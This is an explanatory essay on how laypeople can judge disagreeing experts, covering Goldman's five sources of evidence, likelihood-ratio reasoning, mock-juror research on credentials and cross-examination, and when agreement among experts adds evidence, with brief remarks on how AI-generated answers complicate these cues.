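# How Novices Can Evaluate Experts They Cannot Check

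## Judging an expert whose reasoning you cannot check

People often have to decide whether to believe a specialist whose reasoning they cannot follow, as patients do with surgeons and voters do with economists. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, and it is hardest when two specialists contradict each other.

A juror in a civil trial has to decide whether a solvent caused a factory worker's liver disease. The worker handled the solvent for ten years. His toxicologist testifies that the exposure was high enough to cause the disease, while the factory's toxicologist testifies that it was far too low. Both experts have doctorates and cite animal studies, and each thinks the other got the dose calculation wrong. The juror has not studied chemistry since she was sixteen. She cannot redo the calculation, and she has no time to learn how before she votes at the end of the week.

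The juror is a novice, someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a specialist claim on its merits and knows it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set the terms for most later work on the problem, includes this self-knowledge in his definition. In *Experts* (2001), a novice either has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them enough to use them to settle the dispute. The two toxicologists are putative experts, people whom others present as experts, whether or not they are.

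Goldman defines actual expertise by truth. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also meet an absolute standard, because someone who avoids a few common errors in a field where nearly everyone is badly wrong is still not an expert. And she must be able to use what she knows to reach true answers to new questions. A reputed expert is someone many people believe meets these conditions. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert" for a person who knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly but is largely wrong on the main questions. Both toxicologists could be experts in this weaker sense, which is part of the juror's difficulty.

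Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, argues that having more true beliefs than most people does not make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who immediately supplies the answer whenever anyone asks Max a mathematical question. Max can therefore form far more true mathematical beliefs than most people can, but he is obviously not a mathematician. Grundmann would require an expert to have more evidence than most people of her time, to reason from it better than they do, and to be competent because of this. The added requirement makes little difference to a novice deciding whether to believe Max, since his answers are as good as his friend's. She would go wrong only if she counted Max and his friend as two separate opinions.

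If experts are defined as the people with true views, then often nobody, including the experts, can say who the experts are. The philosopher John Hardwig had already noticed this practical problem in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He preferred to look for sustained and systematic inquiry, because outsiders can sometimes see whether someone has done it. The juror wants an expert who meets Goldman's definition, but has to rely on signs more like the ones Hardwig had in mind.

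### Is lay trust blind?

Hardwig was interested in people who have not done the relevant research, could not do it, cannot assess the results and may not understand them. He used himself as an example, because he believed relativity physics but could not read the books that supported it. He thought such beliefs could be rational, because somebody who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than somebody who deferred to experts.

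But Hardwig was pessimistic about laypeople's ability to check the experts they defer to. A layperson might catch the more obvious quacks by asking good questions, but a patient who suspects her doctor of incompetence generally needs to know what doctors know to confirm it. She can ask other doctors, and then she depends on more experts than before. Hardwig made an exception for evidence that an expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he thought, a rational layperson must either suspend belief or settle the matter on "some admittedly nonrational basis".

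In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called knowledge of this sort blind. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, explains this to mean that the believer may not have the reasons that turn the belief into knowledge, and may only know that somebody else has them. Hardwig accepted the blindness because he thought science could not do without it. His 1985 example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

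This principle is less shocking than it sounds. If A knows that B knows something, A can work out that it is true, because nobody can know something false. Kappel makes this point and concludes that the interesting cases are those where A lacks adequate evidence that B has done her part of the work properly. The juror also lacks that evidence.

Goldman answers the charge of blindness by distinguishing two sets of reasons. The expert has reasons, R, for her conclusion, and the novice usually lacks them. But the novice may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than the other. For example, if the juror learns that the factory's toxicologist has testified for solvent makers in forty trials and never found harm, she can see that this affects how far she should believe him, even if she knows no chemistry.

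This is a weaker refutation than it looks, because Hardwig had said something very similar. He held that deference is rational when the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. He also conceded, in a footnote, that a layperson could resolve a dispute between experts by deferring to the better one, if there were some way to rank them. So Goldman and Hardwig disagree about whether novices can do this ranking. Goldman thinks they sometimes can, but adds that they do not always have the means and that getting them may be hard.

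Hardwig still has defenders. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe Miller's argument about two scientists who look equally trustworthy to a colleague, although the first has sound evidence and the second's is defective. The colleague has the same reasons to trust each of them, yet she gains knowledge only from the first. Some of what justifies her belief must therefore lie with the scientist she trusts. This may well be right about knowledge, but it doesn't help the juror choose between the witnesses, because she has no access to their justification.

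The worry is much older than these papers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one, and argues that the man can't unless he knows medicine himself.

### Why trusting by default does not help

Philosophers also disagree about whether a listener needs any evidence about a speaker before believing her. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley say no. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept what someone presents as true, provided that she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. On Burge's view, you may believe her even though you know nothing about her honesty. Others, following David Hume, require positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. *Epistemological Problems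 of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a problem for each view. Trusting by default seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger, while requiring evidence seems to leave three-year-olds with no right to believe their parents.

The juror does not need to settle that dispute. If she may believe speakers by default, she may believe both the worker's toxicologist and the factory's, who contradict each other. To choose between them, she has to learn something about the two of them or about what other people think. Even a listener who starts from default trust has to respond to such discoveries. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You may be right to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

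### What a novice can check

A toxicologist on the jury would find it easier to judge the witnesses, because she could compare what each one says with what she already believes about solvents and give less credit to the one who gets familiar things wrong. Goldman, following the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, describes scientists as judging one another this way, either directly or through colleagues they have already judged. Both methods rely on the assessor's own opinions about the subject, and a novice has none that she is willing to use.

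Her position is closer to that of someone who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime she did not see. She has no opinion about who did it, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks can be made on experts, whose claims rest on knowledge rather than on having been there.

Part of his answer is that experts also make statements the novice can check. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one whose truth she can check, now or later. For the juror, the claim that the solvent kills liver cells at a certain concentration is esoteric. The claim that the worker's toxicologist gave the opposite opinion in a trial last March is exoteric, if somebody hands her the transcript. A statement can be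 esoteric even when it contains no technical vocabulary. The juror understands "the solvent caused the disease" but still cannot tell whether it is true.

A statement that novices cannot check may also become one they can check later. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver cannot judge beforehand whether a new part will fix her engine, but she can find out afterwards by starting it. If someone keeps making statements of this sort and turning out to be right, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

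The toxicologists' dispute is a poor candidate because nothing that happens later will show the juror how the worker would have fared without the solvent. Any exoteric evidence about these witnesses will have to come from other questions they have answered.

### Five sources and a way to weigh them

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one putative expert over another, and he does not claim that the list is complete:

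- The novice can listen to the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's.
- She can find out how many other putative experts agree with each side.
- She can consult meta-experts, the people or bodies that rate or certify experts, whose verdicts include degrees and professional licences.
- She can look for interests and biases that might distort what each expert believes or says.
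- She can examine each expert's track record, which means past answers set against outcomes that became known later.

Each of these supplies indirect cues, which are evidence about an expert's reliability that a novice can use without assessing the claim itself. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, but Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using any of them as Goldman wants requires expertise.

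To say how much a cue is worth, it helps to have a number. Goldman borrows one from probability theory, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For evidence $E$ and a claim $H$ it is

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

and a person who learns $E$ should multiply her odds on $H$ by it.

Suppose that before any toxicologist testifies, the juror gives the worker's claim one chance in four, or odds of 1 to 3. She thinks the worker's toxicologist would testify to harm in 80 of every 100 cases where a solvent was to blame, and in 20 of every 100 where it was not. The likelihood ratio of his testimony is therefore 80/20, or 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. If she thought he would testify to harm in 80 of every 100 cases whether or not a solvent was to blame, the ratio would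 be 1, and she should stay at 25% no matter how knowledgeable he sounded.

Now the factory's toxicologist denies that the solvent was to blame. If the juror thinks him exactly as reliable, his denial has a ratio of 1/4 for the worker's claim, the two testimonies cancel, and she is back at 25%. But perhaps she has discovered how often he says this sort of thing. Say that he denies harm in 90 of every 100 cases where the solvent is innocent, and also in 60 of every 100 where it is guilty. His denial then has a ratio of 60/90, or 2/3. Her odds come to 8 to 9, about 47%. She has learned no chemistry in the meantime, only something about a witness. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two opinions are linked only through the truth of the matter. That is often false, and it matters a great deal once there are many experts to count.)

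This also helps answer Hardwig, who insisted that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. He argued that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that the expert has evidence for it. That is true of the experts' combined case, but the juror's own case does get stronger whenever the ratio is above 1.

Someone who asks the juror's question of an AI system that knows more toxicology than she does has the same problem. She cannot check the dose calculation in the answer, and she should change her mind only as far as the answer's likelihood ratio allows. She could look for the same five kinds of evidence, but people learned to read those cues in other humans, who study for years and have careers to lose. An AI system can easily produce a fluent argument or a hundred concurring opinions.

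## How experts argue, and what listeners make of it

Both toxicologists argue their cases in front of the juror, so she gets one kind of evidence without asking anyone for it. Goldman distinguishes two ways that hearing an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion.

In direct argumentative justification, the listener gains good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion, and she believes the conclusion on that basis, much as the expert does. A novice can rarely manage this. Most of the premises are esoteric, she cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion, and she does not know what objections other specialists would raise. The two experts will also disagree about how strong the support is, so she still has to decide which of them to believe.

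Indirect argumentative justification requires less of the novice than direct justification does. She infers which speaker knows more from how each performs in the argument. Goldman's indicator is dialectical superiority, which means answering an opponent's points while one's own go unanswered. He explicitly distinguishes this from greater debating skill.

### From a performance to a conclusion

Suppose the factory's toxicologist testifies that the air in the workshop held too little solvent to harm anyone. The worker's toxicologist replies that the only air monitor hung beside an open loading door. He adds that this solvent also passes through the skin, which no air monitor can detect. The factory's toxicologist then suggests that alcohol damaged the worker's liver. The worker's toxicologist replies that three blood tests showed no sign of heavy drinking and that two other people on the same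 production line have the same disease. The factory's toxicologist never addresses skin absorption or the other two people.

The juror doesn't know whether enough solvent gets through skin to matter, or whether two more cases on one line could be chance. But she can see that the worker's toxicologist answered both of his rival's points, and that his rival did not respond to either of the toxicologist's two new ones.

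She then asks what would best explain the score. One good explanation is that the worker's toxicologist knows more about solvents, or is better at using what he knows. From this she infers that he is more likely to be right about this solvent and this liver.

Some confidence leaks out at each step. Say the exchange makes her 70% sure that the worker's toxicologist is the better expert, and say that when two toxicologists disagree, the better one is right 80% of the time. The probability that the worker's toxicologist is right is then

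$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

where the second term covers the possibility that he is the worse expert and happens to be right anyway. So a very lopsided exchange would move someone with no prior view from 50% to 62%. Goldman himself calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator.

He also mentions quickness and smoothness as signs, but calls them "far more tenuous". An expert who replies at once has probably met the objection before and thought about it, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can reply just as quickly without knowing the subject as well.

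### Demeanour for sale

The legal scholar Scott Brewer discussed the same signs in 1998 under the heading of "demeanor". His main worry, which Goldman passes on, is that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they did in the days of the sophists and do now in adversarial legal systems, where each side hires its own witnesses. A lawyer may not even need to coach a witness, because she can interview five toxicologists and hire the one who never hesitates. Brewer also argued that deciding cases by this sort of guesswork about experts denies the parties due process.

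Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, extends the worry from the expert's manner to the score itself. A good coach, he writes, would train an expert to respond confidently to every potential objection, including those the expert cannot really answer. Since the listener cannot judge the content, Guerrero sees virtually no limit to what coaching can achieve. He blurs a distinction by counting looking rattled or speaking haltingly as part of dialectical superiority, whereas Goldman treats such things separately as weaker evidence. But the coaching objection defeats Goldman's version too, because Goldman asks only that the better expert offer "ostensible" rebuttals, and a coach can supply those.

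Levy thinks well-prepared debaters should outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He points to climate change, where an industry shill's replies can sound as good to a layperson as a climatologist's. He suspects that such disputes last partly because both sides appear to have good answers. "Every time" seems too strong, because a debater who has memorised replies may still meet an objection they didn't prepare for, and an experienced expert is more likely to have a reply. But this helps only if someone present knows enough to raise such an objection.

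Goldman's second step also has a gap that coaching doesn't explain. Guerrero separates the question of which expert knows more from whether an expert is saying what she believes. Winning the exchange is evidence only about which expert knows more. If the factory's toxicologist knew more about solvents than anyone else and had decided to mislead the jury, he would probably win every exchange, and the juror would be wrong to infer that his conclusion was true.

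### The feeling that it all makes sense

A listener can also go wrong without comparing the speakers, because one of them makes her feel that she understands. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they have thought about a question for long enough. The feeling of clarity serves as that signal, and people stop investigating when they have it.

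It is reasonable to stop asking questions once we feel we understand, as long as that feeling usually accompanies real understanding. However, someone who wants people to stop asking can try to produce the feeling directly. According to Nguyen, understanding feels partly like ease, because explanations come readily, new facts fit in, and the ideas are simple to pass on to others. A conspiracy theory can provide all of this, since it has a ready explanation for whatever happens next. Nguyen thinks simple numerical scoring systems can too, because they make hard comparisons feel easy.

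In the trial, the factory's toxicologist might tell the jury that the liver is a filter, that filters can handle small amounts of dirt, and that this worker was exposed to only small amounts. The juror could then explain the case to her sister in a sentence, but she might also stop wondering about skin, which the comparison leaves out. Keeping a list of unanswered points would protect her to some extent, because the list stays the same however satisfied she feels.

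### What silence is still worth

These objections mostly concern experts who do answer. They weaken the cue less when an expert fails to answer at all, and likelihood ratios show why.

Suppose that in trials like this one, the better-informed expert leaves 2 in 100 objections unanswered, and the less informed one, after coaching, leaves 10 in 100. A reply then multiplies the odds that an expert is the better informed one by only 98/90, or about 1.09, while silence divides them by 10/2, or 5. Ten replies in a row would multiply the odds by about 2.3 if each were separate evidence, but the same coach prepared all ten, so the increase is smaller. Coaching makes replies nearly useless as evidence. Silence remains informative but becomes rare, and an AI system that always produces some reply would make it rarer still.

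The juror can get a little more from the cue by noticing when an expert doesn't answer the question. If someone asks the factory's toxicologist about skin absorption and he talks for three minutes about air monitors, she can mark the point as unanswered, even though she couldn't tell whether an answer was right. Levy allows roughly this use of dialectical superiority, granting that it can separate people with little familiarity with an issue from those with more.

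An expert may also leave an objection unanswered for innocent reasons. Experts in court answer lawyers' questions rather than debate each other, so the factory's toxicologist may have had a good reply about skin that his lawyer forgot to ask for. Outside court, scientists ignore some objections because they consider them silly. As Guerrero notes, novices often get no chance to watch experts argue.

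### Jargon and credentials

The inferences described so far are ones a novice could reasonably make. To study how people actually judge experts, psychologists usually show a simulated trial to mock jurors, who are volunteers playing the part of a jury.

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) used a case much like the solvent case. They showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial in which a man blamed his cancer on exposure at work to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. The two sides disputed only whether PCBs had caused the cancer, and one expert for each side testified about it.

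The researchers made four versions, which differed only in the testimony of the plaintiff's expert, a biochemist. In two versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 peer-reviewed articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the other two he had degrees from obscure institutions, far fewer articles and a job at a large state university. With each set of credentials, he said plainly in one version that PCBs gave animals liver disease, and in the other he used jargon, saying that the animals had "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The defence expert always had impressive credentials and always spoke in jargon.

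The share of mock jurors who found for the plaintiff was as follows:

| Plaintiff's expert | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke in jargon | 91% | 64% |
| Spoke plainly | 64% | 83% |

Cooper and colleagues explain this with a theory of persuasion. People judge a message by its arguments if they are able and willing to think about it, and otherwise use shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Earlier experimenters had mostly reduced people's willingness, for example by picking a topic that didn't affect them. Jurors presumably want to get the verdict right, so Cooper and colleagues reduced their ability instead, and credentials then appeared to matter.

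The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. The gap between 91% and 64% comes from roughly 11 people out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of .001 for it from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. But running that test on those counts gives about .09 if only a difference in the predicted direction counts, and about .18 if a difference in either direction does. A gap of that size could easily be luck. Their measure of confidence is stronger evidence. It runs from −9 (certain that the defence was right) to +9 (certain that the plaintiff was). With jargon, the average was 6.45 for the impressive expert and 1.28 for the modest one, a statistically significant difference, though still based on fewer than thirty people.

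It also isn't clear that the jargon stopped people from following what the expert said. They averaged 7.27 on a ten-question test about the trial, and scores did not differ between versions. Perhaps they could remember what the expert said without being able to judge it, which is the novice's usual position. But the test was easy enough that it may have missed differences in understanding.

The table also complicates the idea that clarity persuades. When the expert had impressive credentials, he did better in jargon than in plain language. Cooper and colleagues speculate that people may expect a distinguished scientist to be hard to follow and feel let down when he isn't. If the result is real, a speaker can persuade listeners either by making them feel that they understand or by making them feel that he understands far more than they do.

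### Which flaws people notice

Jurors might still be able to judge some of the content, even in a subject they have never studied, because research in different fields often has the same flaws. Bradley McAuliff and a colleague tested this in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010). They gave 223 people eligible for jury service a written case about child sexual abuse, in which a defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility.

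Participants read about one of four versions of a study. One was sound, one had no control group, one had a confound (the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result), and one left room for experimenter bias, where a researcher who expects a certain result may nudge people towards it. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two. Whether the study had been published also affected their ratings of the defendant's guilt.

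The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews thirty years of such research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She lists missing control groups, confounds and experimenter bias as flaws that jurors in several studies failed to recognise, including one study that she published with McAuliff and Nunez in 2009. This seems a little harsh on jurors when it comes to control groups. McAuliff's 2010 participants did notice that one was missing, and Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence* also includes this among the flaws that mock jurors can detect. A missing control group may be easier to spot than a confound because anyone can ask "compared with what?", while spotting a confound requires the reader to think of another explanation herself.

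The newest experiments concern features that scientists use to judge research. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues recruited two groups of laypeople and two groups of people with doctorates, about 90 in each group. Everyone read short criminal cases in which the defence relied on a study of false memory, then rated their confidence in the study and the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100. The studies had either about 10 participants or about 1,000.

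In one pair of groups, some of the studies were also preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan before collecting data. In the other pair, the study was an original experiment, a replication of an earlier one, or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Participants got a glossary of these terms at the start and had to pass a comprehension check before continuing.

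Laypeople had more confidence in studies with more participants. Their average confidence was 53 for small studies and 68 for large ones in the first experiment, and 54 and 65 in the second. They ignored everything else, including preregistration, with average confidence of 60.45 for preregistered studies and 60.44 for the others. People with doctorates ignored preregistration too, but they trusted replications and meta-analyses more than original experiments.

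Ignoring preregistration may not be much of a mistake, since Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered findings in psychology do not necessarily replicate better. Ignoring replication is harder to defend. The result for sample size is also limited, because noticing the difference between 10 people and 1,000 doesn't show that jurors could tell a study of 60 from one of 200. The Palo Alto summary describes other research in which people without instruction failed to see that small samples are more likely to mislead.

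None of this affected what participants thought of the suspect. Average guilt ratings stayed near the middle of the scale in all four groups, even though every study pointed towards innocence. People who trusted the research more were not noticeably more likely to think the suspect innocent. The cases were brief and written, with no trial, so Wiechert and colleagues do not offer the result as evidence about real verdicts. Still, a juror could rate an expert's evidence sensibly and then fail to use that rating.

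### Rebuttals and cross-examination

Courts do not expect jurors to find the flaws in expert testimony on their own. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court named opposing evidence, cross-examination and the judge's instructions as protection against bad science that gets into a trial. With each of these, someone else could point out flaws that a novice would miss.

In one experiment that Kovera supervised, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's study was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who specifically criticised the study's methods. Hearing the critic made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, rather than of the flawed study alone. They convicted more often when the prosecution called either kind of expert, whether the defence expert's study was sound or flawed.

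Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, looked for the reason in three more studies, with materials that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A conventional opposing expert again produced general scepticism. Kovera reports one exception, in which jurors became more discerning after the critic used a visual demonstration to show them the study's flaws and explain how each one undermined the conclusion. The demonstration seems to have worked by giving them a little direct argumentative justification, because they could see for themselves what was wrong.

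These results fit poorly with the idea that jurors keep score between experts. Goldman's novice shifts her trust towards an expert whose criticism of another goes unanswered, but the mock jurors withdrew trust from both experts. That may be sensible if they believed that a lawyer can always find someone to disagree, because the existence of a critic would then be little evidence about the quality of the study. But it also gives anyone with a weak case a reason to hire an expert, because simply having a critic can make the other side's good science look doubtful.

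Cross-examination has a mixed record as well. In Kovera's review, questions from a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors see the problem when a study lacked a control group, but not when a study failed to measure what it claimed to measure or when a psychological test gave inconsistent results. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), either a judge or an attorney asked informed questions about an intelligence test. The questions did not help jurors judge the test in either case.

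Real lawyers may not ask informed questions. Austin gave 95 attorneys a summary of expert testimony about the test. They rated the test lower when it was unreliable but did not write questions that would expose the problem. When the weakness was experimenter bias, some of them wrote questions that would expose it, but as a group they did not rate the test lower. In an earlier study that Kovera describes, attorneys challenged a well-designed study as often as badly designed ones. If lawyers attack good and bad research equally often, the likelihood ratio of an attack is 1, so a juror learns nothing about the quality of the research from the mere occurrence of an attack.

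Questions about the expert himself may do better. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, tested such questions on jurors at a county courthouse. Jurors found the forensic dentist in a hypothetical case less credible after he was cross-examined about how subjective his method was and whether he had seen irrelevant information that could have biased him. Jurors don't need to know dentistry to understand that someone who already knows whom the police suspect may see what he expects to see.

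Cooper and colleagues cite research in which some jurors misunderstood more than half of the judge's instructions on the law. Jurors who understand an instruction may still not follow it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes an experiment from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. Those whom the judge told to ignore this awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection. The experiment concerned a simple fact rather than expert testimony, but it gives little reason to hope that a judge's instructions can stop jurors from trusting an impressive witness.

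Most of these experiments leave out jury deliberation. In *Science in the Jury Box*, a study of how jurors handle mitochondrial DNA evidence, jurors understood the evidence better after deliberating. A juror who understands a point can explain it to the others.

### What people use instead

When mock jurors cannot follow the content of an expert's testimony, they seem to rely on the expert's credentials, whether a journal published the study, how many people took part in it and whether the expert had a reason to be biased. A release from the NSF, the US science agency that funded Cooper's wider research, reports that jurors also consider whether the expert is paid, and that pay and credentials both matter more when the testimony is complex. Cooper and colleagues wondered whether jurors would turn to the expert's posture, smile or clothing if they had no credentials to go on. Guerrero warns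 that such impressions are easy to exploit and often follow prejudices about race, sex and class.

The credentials result does not necessarily show a failure by the mock jurors, because each group heard only one version and couldn't know that the biochemist made the same case whichever university he came from. Listeners should give most of their attention to the argument if they can judge it, and otherwise rely more on whatever else tells them about the speaker. A distinguished career in cancer research is better evidence than a smile. Whether those jurors made a mistake depends on how much more often scientists with impressive credentials are right, which Cooper and colleagues did not set out to measure.

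## Agreement among experts

If the juror can't tell from the argument which toxicologist is right, she might want to know what other toxicologists think. If eleven out of twelve sided with the worker's witness, that would seem a good reason to believe him. US judges long relied on a similar idea when they asked whether an expert's method had won "general acceptance" in its field. Goldman accepts that agreement can be good evidence, but its strength depends on how the eleven came to agree.

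### What a second opinion adds

Suppose the juror starts at even odds this time, and each toxicologist she hears from is right 80% of the time, whether or not the solvent was to blame. When one toxicologist blames the solvent, the likelihood ratio is again 4, and she becomes 80% confident that it was to blame. If a second toxicologist agrees, and the two opinions are related only because both depend on the truth, which statisticians call conditional independence, the combined ratio is 16 and her confidence rises to 94%.

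If something else links them, she needs a more general formula. Write $X$ for the first expert's believing the claim $H$, and $Y$ for the second's believing it. The ratio for both together is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strong the first expert's opinion is as evidence on its own. The second fraction compares how likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong.

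If the second toxicologist copies the first, he is certain to agree in both cases, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the juror stays at 80%. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him is no further evidence that he is right.

Now suppose the second toxicologist agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. The second fraction is 90/60, or 1.5, so the combined ratio is 6 and the juror reaches about 86%. The second toxicologist is still right 80% of the time overall, as often as the first, but his agreement adds less than half of what an independent colleague's would.

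According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion counts as extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who fails this test a non-discriminating reflector. Such a person needn't agree every time. For example, a junior toxicologist who backs his boss in 80% of cases, whether she is right or wrong, is a non-discriminating reflector.

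A second expert can meet the condition by ignoring the first and running his own experiment, or by listening to her reasons, looking for objections she missed and finding that those objections fail. So experts can talk to each other and still give the juror more evidence than one opinion would.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent unless she has evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same third person. He does think a novice may presume some independence among scientists, since they criticise each other's work. That would let her side with the majority when nearly all of them agree, but not when the split is closer. He also says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how the two groups form their beliefs should not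 side with the creationists. Many novices would not know enough about either group to apply this advice.

### Followers who choose well

David Coady objected in 2006 that the number of people who follow an expert can be evidence that the expert is right. Alves and Posselt illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster in their survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record repeat whatever he says about tomorrow, even when he is wrong. Coady thinks their agreement should still make a stranger more confident in the forecast, because people who are bad at forecasting may be good at judging forecasters.

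He is right about this case. Suppose the stranger thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. A forecast of rain then raises her confidence in rain from 50% to 70%. If she also learns that her neighbour trusts him, and that the neighbour trusts nine in ten good forecasters but only one in ten useless ones, her confidence should rise to 86%.

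However, this example satisfies Goldman's condition. As far as the stranger knows, a forecaster who is right about tomorrow is more likely to be a good one, and so more likely to have won the neighbour's trust. Coady refutes only the broader claim that followers never add evidence. A follower adds none if the novice already knows how good the leader is, or knows that the follower would have followed anybody.

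Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further than Coady. She denied that we need any principle that discounts dependent opinions, at least among epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge a question. Alves and Posselt illustrate her argument with a pizza that may have made a coeliac ill. Catarina and Daniel both test it, but only Catarina finds gluten. Abigail, a third food analyst, wasn't there, but she hears both accounts and sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts.

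Lackey would call Abigail's dependence autonomous. Abigail has considered whether Catarina is reliable, watched for contrary evidence and compared the result with what she knows about food testing, so her opinion adds some evidence of its own. If she had just parroted Catarina, her opinion would add nothing, but she also would not have formed it rationally and would not be Catarina's peer. Lackey concludes that irrationality explains why such an opinion is worthless, without any need to mention dependence.

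### Chickens

Barnett replies in *Belief Dependence* that this works only if "peer" means someone equally rational. If it means someone equally accurate, a student who blindly copies a good student's exam answers is the good student's peer, and we still have to explain why the copied answers add nothing.

He also describes a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. A chicken walks past, and Dawn says it is female while the others all say it is male.

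An onlooker who knows all this should be at about 50%. One of the two methods has failed on this chicken, and she has no reason to think it was Dawn's. The millions may have discovered their method separately and never met, but they count as one opinion. (Many copies of the same AI model can be in a similar position.)

Barnett proposes that the value of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it. If you could be certain, given the first person's opinion, that the second person would agree, then the second opinion adds nothing. This explains Abigail's case well. The coeliac learns from her agreement that she trusts Catarina, unless he already knew that, in which case her agreement adds nothing. Her good opinion of Catarina did raise his confidence, but it would have done so even if Abigail had been off sick and never heard about the pizza.

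But an opinion isn't useful just because it is unpredictable. Barnett imagines Chad, who rolls a die during a logic exam and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure that Chad will agree with Beth, but his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers. Chad clearly fails Goldman's condition, because he agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. A novice can ask Barnett's question more easily, but she should then ask Goldman's too.

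Some kinds of dependence between experts make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two contrarians who are each right five times in six and disagree as often as those figures allow. They never share a wrong answer, so whenever they agree, they are right. A milder version of this applies to the juror, who has better reason to believe that the solvent passes through skin if the factory's own toxicologist admits it than if a second witness for the worker says it.

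### Should experts ignore each other?

Novices therefore have a reason to want experts who think for themselves. But experts may have a reason to let their colleagues influence their opinions, since a toxicologist who learns that a good colleague disagrees with her should probably become less confident in her own view.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, suggests that experts can give independent opinions without ignoring their colleagues' views when forming their own beliefs. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately thinks her colleague is more likely to be right. In 2004, FBI examiners who knew the first examiner's conclusion failed to set it aside and confirmed a false fingerprint match to the lawyer Brandon Mayfield.

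Dellsén also offers a proof that agreement is more reliable among more autonomous experts. He compares two groups and assumes that each expert in one is as likely to accept a claim as her counterpart in the other. He also assumes that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true.

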